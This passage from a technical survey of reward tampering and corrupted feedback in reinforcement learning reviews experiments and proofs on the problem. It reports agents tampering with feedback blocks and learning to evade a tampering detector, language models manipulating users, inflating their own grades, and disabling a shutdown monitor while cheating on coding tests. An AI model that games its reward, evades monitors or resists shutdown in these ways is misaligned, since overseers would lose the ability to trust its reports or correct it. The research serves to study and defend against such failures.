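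The sum runs over complete histories. The agent's actual actions don't appear on the right-hand side, so the agent can't change its goal by behaving differently.

Armstrong and colleagues explain this with an envelope. If the agent has to maximize the reward function that someone put in the envelope an hour ago, it can't affect which one that is. If it has to maximize whatever reward function will be in the envelope an hour from now, it can write one itself. If it has to maximize the one that would have been there if the agent had never been switched on, it can still put its own in the envelope, but doing so gives it no information about its goal.

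Everitt and colleagues apply the method to their world of rocks and diamonds. In their example, the safe policy is to go to the user and stay there, and the agent has learned from experience how she updates its reward function. It can predict that she would have told it to gather diamonds if it had followed that policy, so it gathers them. It also has reason to plan for future updates, which may make it more careful about side effects.

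One weakness is that the agent may ignore real corrections. Suppose a robot's safe policy is to stay on its charger, but it mops the floor with bleach and its owner tells it to stop. She wouldn't have given that instruction if the robot had stayed on the charger, so the robot may disregard it. As a safeguard, Everitt and colleagues suggest making the agent ignore possible changes to its learning process, just as their gridworld agent ignored later changes to its goal. People could then replace the process with one that returns the agent's current reward function.

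The agent also has to estimate what people would have said under the safe policy, because nobody can observe it. According to Everitt and colleagues, it can learn to do this if people's updates arise in the same way in the real world as they would have then. This condition is hard to meet when the agent has already changed the people it learns from. What someone says after a year with a flattering assistant may be poor evidence of what she would have wanted without it.

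Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that making a learning process uninfluenceable requires the designers to settle a great deal in advance, because a process that people can modify while the agent is running will almost certainly be riggable. If the process is "ask a parent", the designers have to define both "ask" and "parent".

Even an uninfluenceable learning process can settle on a bad goal. A commenter on *Learning and manipulating learning* imagines a process that always returns the same reward function, which counts how often the agent's teacher smiles. The agent can't change this function, but it has a strong incentive to drug the teacher into smiling. For this reason, the commenter thinks the mathematical approach is probably a dead end. That seems too harsh. Although the definition of uninfluenceability doesn't protect the teacher, it does rule out one kind of manipulation.

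### When people change their minds

In the cases so far, each person already had an answer to give, even if the agent could choose whom to ask. But what an agent shows people may also change what they want. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Micah Carroll and co-authors model this by letting a person's state of mind change along with the rest of the world. That state includes beliefs, emotions and preferences, and it determines how the person rates whatever the agent does.

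In one example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man named Bob. He rates the first one at −100, but seeing it turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and he rates each later one at 100. If the system adds up Bob's ratings as he gives them, the total for three conspiracy theories is −100 + 100 + 100 = 100, so it will always show them to him if it plans at least three steps ahead.

The designer could have the system use only Bob's initial ratings. That protects him if he starts out disliking conspiracy theories. But if he starts out believing them, the system will keep him believing and draw him back in if he loses interest.

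Another option is to use the ratings Bob would have given at each moment if the system had done nothing, which closely resembles the counterfactual remedy. This lets people change their minds in their own way, but it can still go wrong. Carroll and co-authors adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man called Derek has a strong ambition to be a poet but does nothing about it. He would keep the ambition if the assistant left him alone, so it pushes him to write. Once he is a poet, he dislikes it and rates every step at −10. The assistant carries on because it uses the ratings he would have given if left alone, and he would then never have come to dislike poetry.

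Their own proposal permits influence only if the person would be at least as happy with the result as with no AI, under every set of preferences they could come to have. For Bob, the only policy that meets this condition is doing nothing. Shortsighted agents don't solve the problem either, because they ignore delayed harms, such as the trust a website loses by using clickbait.

A designer can't tell from the numbers alone which of Bob's states of mind should count. Carroll and co-authors point out that the influence can seem desirable in a different story with the same numbers. If Bob had started out hating exercise and come to love it, many people would be glad that the system had kept pushing. The designer therefore has to decide which kinds of influence are legitimate, even with a better learning algorithm.

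*Constructive Alignment* (2026) addresses the same difficulty. If people form their preferences partly through using a system, the system helps produce the signals its designers want it to satisfy, so users' satisfaction is weak evidence that it has respected what they wanted.

*On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024) trained language models on feedback from simulated users. The results suggest that training may lead a model to single out and manipulate the users whose feedback it can exploit, even if they are a very small fraction of all users.

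### When a model writes the answers that people compare

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes several answers to a prompt, and people choose the ones they prefer. The developers train a second program, the reward model, to predict these choices, and then train the language model to get high scores from it. The language model's reward is therefore learned from answers it wrote itself. The comparisons record which answers people preferred but not why.

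Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, tested what can happen as a result. They first trained a model, Qwen2.5-7B, to respond in two ways to prompts containing "can you". About half its answers were good but kept mentioning "AI", while the others didn't mention it but were unhelpful or harmful. They then collected four answers to each of 5,120 prompts, had GPT-4.1 rank them for helpfulness and harmlessness, and paired the highest- and lowest-ranked answers to each prompt for comparison.

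In 41.21% of the comparisons, the preferred answer mentioned AI and the rejected one did not. The reverse happened in only 0.12%. When 20 people judged answers to 1,000 prompts, the figures were similar, at 36.05% and 1.31%. The judges were choosing better answers. When two answers differed mainly in whether they mentioned AI, GPT-4.1 chose the one that did not 79.4% of the time, so it was not favoring the word itself.

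The reward model learned the opposite preference. Given pairs of answers with similar content, it scored the one that mentioned AI higher 76.9% of the time. Training the language model against these scores raised the share of its answers that mentioned AI from 19.4% to 100%. Training directly on the comparisons also brought the share to 100%. Without further training, picking the highest-scoring of 16 answers raised it from 20% to 60%. The researchers got similar increases with nine other biases, including sexism, promotion of Coca-Cola and a concern for self-preservation.

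This learning process is riggable by Armstrong and colleagues' definition, because the same judges would have produced a different reward model if the language model had written different answers. But the language model didn't need a plan to rig it, which makes it more like the robot that backs into a shelf than the one that tilts its camera. The researchers built in the connection between good answers and the word "AI", and the training amplified it.

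Choosing the best of 16 answers raised the share that mentioned AI from 11.0% to 33.2%, even when those answers were only slightly better than the others. The share didn't rise when there was almost no difference in quality. The effect also occurred without the trigger phrase. In a model with the same habit on all prompts, the share rose from 45.4% to 97.2%.

The bias can spread through the comparisons or through the model's own answers, and Hahm and colleagues tested the two routes separately. They first used the biased comparisons to train two other models that had no such link between quality and bias. The share of answers mentioning AI rose from 10.0% to 21.4% in one and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the other. They then scored the original model's answers with four independent reward models, all of which gave higher scores to answers that didn't mention AI when the content was otherwise similar.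 Choosing the highest-scoring answer still increased the bias, because the good answers were the ones that mentioned AI. Decoupled feedback, which separates what people judge from what the agent does, could therefore address the first route but not the second.

The remedies that reduced the bias also made the answers improve less. When the researchers repeated the procedure with new comparisons, the bias was growing much more slowly by the fifth round, but the answers were also improving much more slowly. They also tried three reward models designed to resist such errors. With one of them, every answer mentioned AI, and the trained model beat the original more than 90% of the time. The other two kept the share of answers mentioning AI to 59% and 67%, but the trained models then beat the original only 64% and 70% of the time.

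Hahm and colleagues leave open whether this happens in ordinary training, where nobody deliberately links a bias to better answers. But they cite earlier evidence that reward models trained to prefer truthful statements can show a political bias, so a link between a desirable quality and an unwanted one can arise unintentionally.

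## Detecting a corrupted reward and separating feedback from action

The language model that learned to mention AI could not have found the mistake by trying more answers, because it would only have collected more of the same scores. An agent can discover that its reward is wrong only by comparing the reward with something else. An agent that learns from reward alone has nothing else to compare it with, and cannot even rule out the hypothesis that its reward is simply whatever number arrives.

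### Two worlds with one record

Everitt and colleagues (2017) modeled the problem as a corrupt-reward Markov decision process. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, the probability that each action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each state. The corrupt version adds a corruption function C_s, which maps the intended reward in state s to the observed one. The agent always knows which state it is in. It doesn't know which environment it faces out of a class M of possible environments, so it doesn't know the intended rewards or the corruption function.

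An agent's regret is the intended reward it misses over t steps, compared with the best policy for its environment. Its worst-case regret, Reg(M, π) for a policy π, is its regret in whichever environment of the class gives the largest value. Suppose rewards take equally spaced values from 0 to 1, and the class contains every possible intended reward function and every possible corruption function. The paper's no-free-lunch theorem then states that for any policy π, any starting state and any t,

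Reg(M, π) ≥ ½ × (the largest Reg(M, π′) of any policy π′)

However cleverly an agent experiments, its worst-case regret is at least half that of the worst possible agent.

For example, a robot chooses at each step whether to be in the kitchen or the shower. It observes a reward of 0 in the kitchen and 1 in the shower.

| World | Intended reward in the kitchen | Intended reward in the shower | What the sensor does | Observed rewards |
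|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest sensor | 0 | 1 | Reports the reward | 0 and 1 |
| Reversed sensor | 1 | 0 | Reports the opposite | 0 and 1 |

Every experiment the robot can run has the same result in both worlds. If it spends 70 of 100 steps in the shower, its true reward is 70 with the accurate sensor and 30 with the reversed one. The two totals always add up to 100, so in at least one world the robot gets 50 or less, where the best policy would get 100. Its worst-case regret is therefore at least 50, compared with 100 for the worst possible agent.

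If the robot starts out 99% sure that its sensor is accurate, it will still be exactly 99% sure after a million steps, because every observation is equally likely whether or not the sensor is accurate. The robot may have good reason to start with a prior that favors accurate sensors, but experience can't correct that prior if it is wrong.

Real sensors are rarely wrong everywhere, so a designer might tell the agent that only a few states are corrupt. Everitt and colleagues prove that this can still leave the agent with almost the worst possible regret, even if it can reach every state, stay wherever it likes, and find many states with high rewards. Suppose there are ten states whose rewards run from 0.1 to 1.0, with at most two of them corrupt. The agent visits all ten and settles on the one it estimates to be best. The same observations also fit a world where that state is really worth 0.1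 and the state with the lowest reading is worth 1.0. In that world, the agent gets 0.9 less reward than it could at every step from then on. This can happen both to an agent that maximizes observed reward and to one that tries to maximize the intended reward and uses the observed reward only as evidence.

In one simulation, an agent moved around a small grid with one goal tile worth 0.9 and one corrupt tile that gave an observed reward of 1 but an intended reward of 0. After a million steps, Q-learning had averaged an observed reward of 0.92 and an intended reward of 0.009.

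Random errors do much less harm. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026), tests score a group of responses, and with probability p all the scores in the group flip. If every response in the group gets its score from the tests, the expected learning signal is 1 − 2p times the uncorrupted one. With a 20% chance of flipping, the model still learns in the right direction, at 60% of the strength. According to the paper, this result depends on its particular corruption rule and doesn't hold for faulty verifiers in general. *Corruption-Tolerant Asynchronous Q-Learning with Near-Optimal Rates* (2025) lets an adversary choose the false rewards, but chance determines which samples the adversary can change. In both cases the agent keeps getting some accurate readings of every state, whereas the robot in the shower never gets one.

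### Learning about one room from another

Besides quantilization, in which an agent picks at random among high-scoring options, the 2017 paper proposes changing what the agent can observe. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns the reward of a state only by being in it, so if the shower breaks the sensor, no reading contradicts the shower's high reward. But the robot could ask a person in the kitchen what showering is worth. Everitt and colleagues call this decoupled feedback. In each state s, the agent receives a report on the reward of a randomly chosen state s′, which may differ from s. The report is blank if that reward can't be observed from s.

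Suppose the robot knows that at most one of its two rooms is corrupt.

| What the robot learns in each room | Report in the kitchen | Report in the shower | Intended rewards still possible (kitchen, shower) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The reward of that room only | Kitchen 0 | Shower 1 | (0, 0), (0, 1) or (1, 1) |
| The rewards of both rooms | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | Kitchen 0, shower 1 | (0, 1) |

With decoupled feedback, any answer other than (0, 1) would require both rooms to be corrupt, which the robot knows is false.

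In general, suppose that at most q states are corrupt and that the agent can get from any state to any other. It can then learn every intended reward in a finite expected time if it can observe each state's reward either from some state that the designers have made safe from corruption or from more than 2q states. In the second case, a majority vote gives the right answer. With one corrupt state, three reports are enough, because the two uncorrupted ones must agree. The two-room robot had only two reports, and succeeded because they happened to match. If the kitchen had reported (0, 1) and the shower (0, 0), the robot would have known that one room was corrupt but not which.

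Ordinary reinforcement learning meets these conditions only if nothing is corrupt. A careful human evaluation, given once the agent is back in the laboratory, can meet them, and so can stories about what people value, which an agent can hear in many places. Watching what a person does is a borderline case, because her actions mainly give information about states she can reach from where she is. For example, an agent in room B may always see a person try to stay there, although she ends up in room A half the time. She may want to stay and often fail, or she may want to leave and often fail while the agent misperceives her actions whenever it is in room B. If the agent thinks misperception is the less likely explanation, it will conclude she prefers room B and stay there for good, even if that is the wrong room.

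This assumes that errors depend on where the agent is when it asks, rather than on what it asks about. If a person is wrong about showers and gives the same answer in every room, a majority vote over her answers will be wrong too.

Experiments on the sensor can change how it corrupts the reward. Everitt and colleagues assume that the corruption function stays fixed, and they leave open what happens when the agent can influence it. A designer could represent lasting damage by counting every room twice, once with a working sensor and once with a broken one. A house with ten rooms then has 20 states, ten of them corrupt. A majority vote would need more than 20 reports, but there are only 20 states to supply them, so the agent can be sure of the truth only if the designers keep some state safe from corruption.

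Independent evidence also helps only if the agent uses it properly. Nik Khah (2026) tested this with language models in *Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One*. In the game, one of two buttons gives a point, and a scorekeeper reports the results. After four rounds, the buttons may swap, and the scorekeeper may start reporting the opposite of every result. The log is identical whether only the buttons swap or only the scorekeeper starts lying. The prompt then adds one verified record of a later round's true result, which is enough to tell these two cases apart.

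Qwen2.5-72B caught the lying scorekeeper every time, but it also misclassified an honest one as lying 38% of the time when nothing had changed. It got all of these cases right when the prompt stated what had happened, so it could understand the question. Its accuracy with honest scorekeepers also fell by about 35 percentage points when the record was for the sixth round instead of the fifth, which should make no difference. An agent that misjudged honest scorekeepers this often would discard a lot of correct feedback. However, this is an older model that had to answer with a single letter and no written reasoning, so newer models that reason first may do much better.

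### Asking about an action other than the one taken

Uesato, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval*, developed a version of decoupled feedback that works with standard learning algorithms. Their agent learns from approval, a supervisor's rating of how good an action is in the present state, including its later consequences, so it only has to choose the action with the highest approval now. At each step, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy π. It carries out one, a, and asks the supervisor to rate the other, q.

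Suppose that the action carried out can shift the feedback by some amount c(a), whatever the question. The agent receives A(q) + c(a), where A(q) is the supervisor's honest approval of q. It then adjusts its settings in proportion to

(A(q) + c(a)) × ∇ log π(q)

The factor ∇ log π(q) is the score of q, the direction in which to move the settings to make q more likely. Because a and q are independent, the expected adjustment splits into two parts:

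E[A(q) ∇ log π(q)] + E[c(a)] × E[∇ log π(q)]

The last factor is zero:

E[∇ log π(q)] = Σ π(q) × ∇π(q)/π(q) = ∇ Σ π(q) = ∇1 = 0

The action probabilities always add up to 1, so any change to the settings that makes some actions more likely makes others less likely by the same total. The corruption therefore cancels out, and the agent learns on average as if the feedback were uncorrupted.

If the agent requests feedback on the action it carries out, the corruption remains. The extra term is then E[c(a) ∇ log π(a)], which equals ∇E[c(a)], the direction in which expected corruption grows fastest. Ordinary reinforcement learning pushes the agent in this direction.

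The paper's appendix gives an example with two actions, which can be applied to the mopping robot. The supervisor's approval is 1 for mopping and 0 for tilting the camera, but tilting adds 10 to whatever feedback arrives. The robot currently chooses each action half the time, so the score is +0.5 for tilting and −0.5 for mopping.

| Action carried out | Action asked about | Feedback | Push toward tilting |
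|---|---|---|---|
| Tilt | Tilt | 0 + 10 = 10 | +5 |
| Tilt | Mop | 1 + 10 = 11 | −5.5 |
| Mop | Tilt | 0 | 0 |
| Mop | Mop | 1 | −0.5 |

The average push is −0.25, toward mopping, as it would be with accurate feedback. If the robot always asked about the action it carried out, only the +5 and −0.5 would occur, and the average would be +2.25, toward tilting.

Tilting the camera, whether on purpose or by backing into a shelf, doesn't make the robot more likely to tilt it in future. The supervisor doesn't have to recognize tampering, as long as she rates the task correctly. But the corruption cancels only on average. Single adjustments in the table are as large as 5.5, compared with at most 0.5 for uncorrupted feedback, so the robot may need many more samples to learn the same thing.

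### Where the cancellation fails

Uesato and colleagues think their assumption is too strong for many real situations. It fails if an action raises the feedback specifically for questions about that action. For example, a robot might persuade its supervisor that tilting cameras is a good idea. Suppose tilting adds 10 only when the question is about tilting. In the table, the feedback of 11 then becomes 1, and the average push is +1, toward tilting.

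The result also depends on how often the robot tilts. If it does so with probability p, the average push toward tilting is

p(1 − p)(10p − 1)

This is negative as long as p is below 10%, so a robot that seldom tilts will learn to tilt even less, while one that already tilts often will learn to tilt more. This fits the researchers' suggestion that the method might still be safe if the agent rarely chooses such actions.

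A fault that replaces the feedback with a fixed number is less dangerous. If tilting the camera makes the reading 1 regardless of the question, the updates from those steps cancel out. The robot still learns to mop from the other steps, at half the speed if the camera is tilted half the time. But if the camera stays tilted permanently, the robot stops learning.

The robot's actions and questions can be correlated over the whole of training even if it chooses them independently at each step. Uesato and colleagues tried choosing questions independently with Q-learning, which keeps a running estimate of each action's value. When the policy favors tilting, the robot is more likely both to tilt and to ask about tilting, so over training, questions about tilting tend to coincide with inflated answers. The researchers corrected for this by making an update larger when the question was an unlikely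 one. In 100 runs of the two-action example, Q-learning mostly preferred the good action in 98% with the correction and 15% without it. An agent that asked about its own actions did so in none.

The supervisor also has to judge actions that the agent doesn't take, so she must predict their effects. If her approval is wrong, separating feedback from action won't help.

### Feedback stored in movable blocks

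Kumar, Uesato and colleagues (2020) built *REALab*, a simulated 3D world, to test how agents behave when they can alter their own feedback. Ordinary simulators deliver the reward over a channel that the agent can't affect. In REALab, the feedback is the distance between two blocks. A program sets this distance, but the agent can push, carry or throw the blocks before it reads the distance. Moving one block falsifies the next reading, while moving the other falsifies every later reading.

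In the main task, the agent collects small apples worth 1 each. It can also stand on a sensor to unlock a door to a large apple, which is worth 10 and ends the episode. Uesato and colleagues counted an episode as tampering if the reading ever differed from the true feedback by more than 10. Their supervisor was a neural network that could already do the task and was not designed to discourage tampering.

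| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| The same, with a penalty from a tampering detector | 84% | 1.2 |
| Q-learning from approval | 26% | 9.5 |
| Q-learning from decoupled approval | 12% | 11.9 |
| Policy gradient from approval | 18% | 13.4 |
| Policy gradient from decoupled approval | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained with a reward it could not touch | 6% | 14.8 |

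The agent in the last row, the baseline, had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% is a rough estimate of how often an agent disturbs them by accident. The comparison is necessary because, as Kumar and colleagues acknowledge, they have no principled way to distinguish active tampering from a failure to keep the blocks in order.

Most of the improvement over ordinary reinforcement learning came from using approval, even without decoupling, because an agent that looks only one step ahead has no reason to walk over to the blocks. But the agent still picked up blocks when its route to an apple took it past them. Decoupling removed much of this opportunistic tampering, and with the policy gradient it reduced the tampering rate to the baseline. The blocks don't strictly satisfy the assumption behind the proof, so the method can work even when that assumption doesn't quite hold.

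The evidence for decoupling itself is still thin. Each figure is an average over two training runs. In a second task, where the supervisor did discourage tampering, the approval agents tampered in only 1% to 3% of episodes, whether or not they used decoupling. In 1,000 small, randomly generated worlds where the corruption didn't depend on the question, the decoupled policy gradient came within 20% of the supervisor's performance every time, compared with 35% of the time without decoupling.

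The tampering detector caught every episode with tampering when the agent hadn't trained against it. An agent that did train against it learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without setting off the detector. Decoupled approval avoids this problem because it gives the agent no reason to look for ways to evade detection.

Some later experiments separate feedback from action in other ways. In *Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?*, Africa and Ting (2025) trained two small language models that answered a question and then graded their own answers. When the grade was also the reward, Llama-3.1-8B learned to give its summaries nearly full marks, which exceeded their measured quality by about 0.92 on average. That quality stayed at about 0.05, compared with 0.20 for a model rewarded on quality. When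 the reward ignored the grade, the gap was still about 0.55, so removing the incentive reduced the inflation but didn't make the grades accurate. Neither this experiment nor MONA, the shortsighted training method whose overseer rates the action the agent takes, tests the central feature of decoupled approval, which is asking for feedback on an action chosen independently of the one taken.

### Judging an action before the agent carries it out

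A simpler way to protect a rating is to collect it before the agent acts. Uesato and colleagues describe an agent that proposes each action to a person and waits for her rating before taking it. They consider this impractical, and one advantage of decoupled approval is that the supervisor can give feedback later.

*Corrigibility Transformation* describes goals that make accepting correction slightly more rewarding than refusing it. It uses the same timing, but a program issues the reward instead of a person. The reward depends only on the present state and the chosen action, so the program can issue it after the agent selects the action and before the agent carries it out. If the robot chooses to tilt its camera, the camera is still straight when the program issues the reward.

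The paper proves that such an agent has no incentive to tamper with its goal, even if training goes wrong and the agent comes to value the reward signal instead of what the signal stands for. But the proof applies only if the agent still cares about nothing beyond the immediate reward and its mistaken goal agrees with the intended one until something alters it. The proof also assumes that an action has the same effects whatever goal the agent has. Timing doesn't protect against earlier damage either, so if the robot knocked its camera yesterday, today's ratings may already be wrong.

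In practice, the reward would come from a critic, a part of the network that learns to predict how well each action will turn out. The paper cautions that a critic trained to be accurate might steer the agent toward actions whose results are easy to predict. It suggests setting two critics against each other to remove this incentive. It also warns that an agent with no incentive to prevent its own shutdown may still do so as a side effect.

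Its experiments test whether agents accept shutdown, not whether they tamper with their reward. In a gridworld where a shutdown signal arrived 90% of the time, agents with the transformed goal accepted it in 89% to 92% of runs, while agents with other goals accepted it in less than 10%. In another experiment, three language models had to write code that could pass its tests only by cheating, while a monitor watched their reasoning and could shut them down. The models disabled the monitor 73% of the time when their goal was simply to pass, and 1% of the time when the prompt gave them the transformed version of that goal. With the transformed goal, they still cheated in about 92% of cases, which is expected because the transformation makes a goal open to correction but doesn't improve it.

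### When the agent decides whether to see its reward

In all these designs, the agent always receives some reward value. But it may receive none if its supervisor goes home or if it is a robot working where no camera can see it. Monitored Markov decision processes model such cases. The environment produces a reward at every step, and a separate monitor determines whether the agent sees it. The agent's actions can affect the monitor, and using the monitor may carry a penalty.

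*Beyond Optimism* (2024) gives the example of an agent that earns a reward for reaching the right-hand end of a row of cells. It can press a button to turn on monitoring, which lets it see its rewards but carries a penalty. The best policy is to walk to the right with monitoring off, because the reward counts whether or not the agent sees it. To find this out, however, the agent first has to press the button purely as an experiment. An agent that treated a missing reward as zero would wrongly conclude that reaching the end with monitoring off earns nothing.

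This model keeps the task separate from the signal. *Model-Based Exploration in Monitored Markov Decision Processes* (2025) points out that the task doesn't change when a supervisor leaves, because she would still give the same rewards if she were there. An agent that understands this gains nothing merely by sending her away. But if it can never see any rewards, it can't tell which policy is best, like the robot with two possible sensors. *Generalization in Monitored Markov Decision Processes (Mon-MDPs)* (2025) calls such cases hopeless, since any policy could be the best one.

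If only some rewards are permanently hidden, the agent can assume the worst about them. In one example, going up leads to gold, going right leads to a snake, and going left leads to either a snake or a larger treasure, but the agent can never observe which. A pessimistic agent goes up, even if the larger treasure is on the left.

A mopping robot that followed this rule would assume the worst about any floor it couldn't see, so it would keep its lens clear as long as covering the lens left the reward blank. It would also avoid working in a corner that its camera never reaches, even if its owner wanted that corner clean. But if the robot hung a photograph of clean tiles in front of the lens, it would receive a high reward instead of a blank, and the rule would not apply.

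## What experiments with learning systems have found

An agent may have a strong incentive to interfere with its reward but never discover how. It may also settle into interference that yields less reward than doing the intended task, a possibility that an analysis of incentives leaves out. Two gridworld studies from November 2026 found agents doing this.

### A button that satisfies every need

Metoyer (2026), in *Satisfied, Not Solving*, gave agents a reward modelled on hunger. The main task takes place on a small grid, where an agent has up to 640 steps to pick up a key, unlock a door and reach a goal. An agent that moves at random seldom gets there, so designers often add a second reward for useful steps along the way. Here the agent had three needs, for seeing new views, picking things up and opening doors. Each need starts at 0.5, grows a little at every step up to a maximum of 1, and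 falls when the matching event happens. Together they make up a drive:

drive = view² + pickup² + door²

The extra reward at each step is the amount by which the drive falls, and it is negative when the drive rises.

Metoyer then turned one of the agent's seven actions, which normally does nothing, into a button that sets all three needs to zero. Pressing it is input tampering, because it changes the needs that the reward function reads but not the function itself.

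However often the agent presses, its extra reward for the episode cannot exceed 0.75. The drive starts at 3 × 0.5² = 0.75 and cannot fall below zero, and whatever the agent gains from a later fall it has already lost in the rise before it. For example, if each need grows by 1/160 per step, then ten steps after a press each need has reached 0.0625 and the drive is about 0.012. The agent has lost about 0.012 in reward over those steps, and a second press only restores that amount.

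Reaching the goal quickly adds almost 1 to the total reward. Metoyer checked 200 layouts of the grid and found that each had a route with one or two button presses that earned at least 1.46 in total. An agent that maximized its reward would therefore press the button and then solve the task, but very few of the trained agents did.

| Growth of needs per step | Results rescaled in each batch? | Solved without the button | Solved with the button | Share of steps spent pressing at the end |
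|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/160 | Yes | 20 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 6.1% |
| 1/160 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 9.6% |
| 1/40 | Yes | 11 of 20 | 1 of 20 | 27.0% |
| 1/40 | No | 20 of 20 | 0 of 20 | 18.9% |

In a second task, with a different layout of doors, the button reduced successful runs from 20 of 20 to none. The button also made the extra reward worse than no extra reward. With the settings in the first row, agents with only the task reward solved the main task in 11 of 20 runs.

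### How early presses crowd out the task

An agent that picks among seven actions at random presses the button on 14.3% of its steps, or about 91 times in a full episode. A press at the start of an episode gives an immediate reward of 0.75, and a later press gives a reward equal to the drive's level at that point. The learning algorithm, PPO, makes an action more likely when it turns out better than expected, so pressing becomes more common. After 200,000 steps of training with rescaled results, the typical agent pressed the button on 25% of its steps when its needs grew slowly and on 71% when they grew fast.

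By then the needs are close to zero most of the time. Picking up the key or opening the door relieves them very little, so the extra reward no longer guides the agent toward the goal. Pressing the button again also earns little, so the agents press it less. At the slower growth rate, they ended up pressing it less often than they would by chance, so they were not pressing compulsively. Their other choices stayed almost random. They picked up the key in 73% to 92% of episodes but opened the door in only 14% to 17%.

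Of the 80 agents with a button in the main task, 79 reached the goal at least once, typically within the first 30,000 steps. Of the 77 that reached it but still failed in the end, 7 had partly learned the task before losing it, and most never learned it. Metoyer suspects that frequent rewards for relief outweigh the rare reward for reaching the goal, because PPO rescales the results in each small batch of experience and the relief rewards determine the scale. This explanation is untested, and it is incomplete if agents without rescaling fail for the same reason.

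The cap limits what an agent can gain by abandoning the task, but it did not help because these agents were not choosing actions by comparing gains. Their almost random behaviour already collected 93% to 96% of the cap, so they could learn little more from the extra reward. In a simplified version of the grid, the button is worth only 0.012 to a perfect planner when needs grow slowly. A causal influence diagram would show a path through the button, but a designer who knew how weak the incentive was would probably have ignored that path.

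A small penalty of 0.1 per press was enough for all 20 agents to learn the task, although 7 of them still pressed at least once per episode. With a penalty of 0.01, only 3 of the 20 learned it. Metoyer had predicted in writing that a penalty of 0.1 would not be enough.

Some agents without a button exploited another weakness in the reward by repeatedly dropping the key and picking it up again, since each pickup relieved a need. With rescaled results, 9 of 20 agents did this when needs grew by 1/40 per step, and 18 of 20 did at 1/30. It was a poor strategy because their other two needs stayed near the maximum. At a still faster growth rate, agents that did this averaged an extra reward below −1.2 per episode. The sensors and the reward function worked as designed, so this was gaming, not tampering. In the second task, agents tried this strategy early in training and nearly all gave it up.

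### A reward chosen by search

A designer might try to avoid such weaknesses by testing many rewards and keeping the best. *Found by Search, Broken by a Shortcut* (Metoyer, 2026) tested 240 rewards built from four needs, with dropping an object as the fourth. Each reward had 12 adjustable numbers and was scored by how well agents learned two tasks with it. The reward chosen from one of the two searches also helped on a third task not used in the selection. On that task, success averaged over all of training was 0.457, against 0.004 for agents with only the task reward.

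Metoyer then trained new agents with this reward on the key-and-door task, with and without a free button that set the needs to zero.

| | Without the button | With the button |
|---|---|---|
| Success averaged over training | 0.829 | 0.136 |
| Runs that solved the task | 20 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Extra reward per episode (maximum 0.640) | 0.592 | 0.637 |
| Share of steps spent pressing in the last tenth of training | 0.004% | 7.9% |

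Agents with only the task reward averaged 0.286 on the same task, so adding a reward selected for being helpful had again become worse than adding none. The search could not have prevented this, because the worlds used to compare the candidates had no button. Metoyer recommends including any exploit the designer can anticipate. This doesn't cover unanticipated exploits, which an exploring agent is well placed to find.

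In both studies Metoyer added the button, and the agents found it by acting at random. Each press then caused a new fault by separating the needs from the events they were supposed to track. The results are strong for this set-up, but they come from one author, one learning algorithm and a few small grids. Metoyer also did not vary the setting that encourages PPO to act at random. That setting could matter a great deal, because the failed agents acted almost at random.

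### The noisy television

An agent can also get stuck when its sensors and reward code work correctly. Researchers often encourage exploration with a curiosity bonus. The agent learns to predict what it will see next, and the bonus is the size of its error. In familiar places the predictions improve and the bonus shrinks, so the agent moves on. But it can't learn to predict the static on a television, so it keeps earning the bonus for watching. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) reports that this problem appeared in 1991, as soon as researchers tried the idea in environments with randomness.

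Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested curiosity bonuses in 54 simulated environments, mostly video games. With no other reward, one agent discovered 11 levels of Super Mario Bros. The researchers did not see the television problem in these games. To create it, they started with a maze of nine rooms and a reward of 1 for reaching the last. Agents with only that reward never reached that room, while agents that also had a curiosity bonus usually learned to reach it every time. The researchers then added a television and an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the last room with enough training.

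The agent with the remote control leaves its reward channel intact, and the bonus still measures prediction error, as intended. The fault is in using prediction error as a proxy for something worth learning, and that fault existed before the agent touched the remote. Orseau's first knowledge-seeking agent had the same weakness.

Burda and colleagues also let two curious agents play Pong against each other, and the rallies grew so long that they accidentally broke the game's emulator. It stopped responding to the players and cycled randomly through background colours. The agents had caused a fault that produced the kind of unpredictable picture their bonus rewards. Nothing suggests that they were aiming for it, since long rallies were already earning them reward.

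In *Curiosity-Critic*, Bhaskara and Wang (2026) measured how much such a trap impairs learning. Each cell in half of their 900-cell grid shows a fixed pattern of 200 black or white pixels, while cells in the other half show new random pixels on every visit. After 35,000 steps, they tested how well each agent could predict the fixed half. An agent that guessed grey for every pixel would have an error of √200 × 0.5, or about 7.07.

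| What the agent gets a bonus for | Final error on the fixed half |
|---|---|
| Prediction error | 7.11 |
| The fall in error after one round of learning | 2.94 |
| Nothing (it moves at random) | 2.35 |
| Prediction error minus estimated noise | 1.86 |
| Prediction error minus the true noise | 1.74 |

The first agent spent all its time among the random pixels after the first few thousand steps and learned nothing about the rest. The fourth agent has a second network that estimates how much error would remain however long it trained. Its bonus is

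current error − error that no amount of training would remove

so static soon pays nothing. This is close in spirit to rewarding information gain, the repair that Orseau and his co-authors made to the knowledge-seeking agent. Learning what is unlearnable turned out to be quick, as the estimate for the random cells was within 5% of the truth after 400 steps.

An earlier remedy counted only errors about things the agent's actions affect. This works when the agent only watches the static, but not when it can change the picture with a remote, because its actions then affect the picture. In *Demystifying the Mechanisms Behind Emergent Exploration in Goal-conditioned RL* (2025), agents could not influence the noise, and success fell modestly, by about 8% with one method and 11% with another. The second method used a novelty bonus, and its agents spent two to four times as long in the room with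 the television. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (2025) still calls reliable exploration around such noise an open problem, and Bhaskara and Wang have tested their solution only on the grid.

### From the bucket to the boat race

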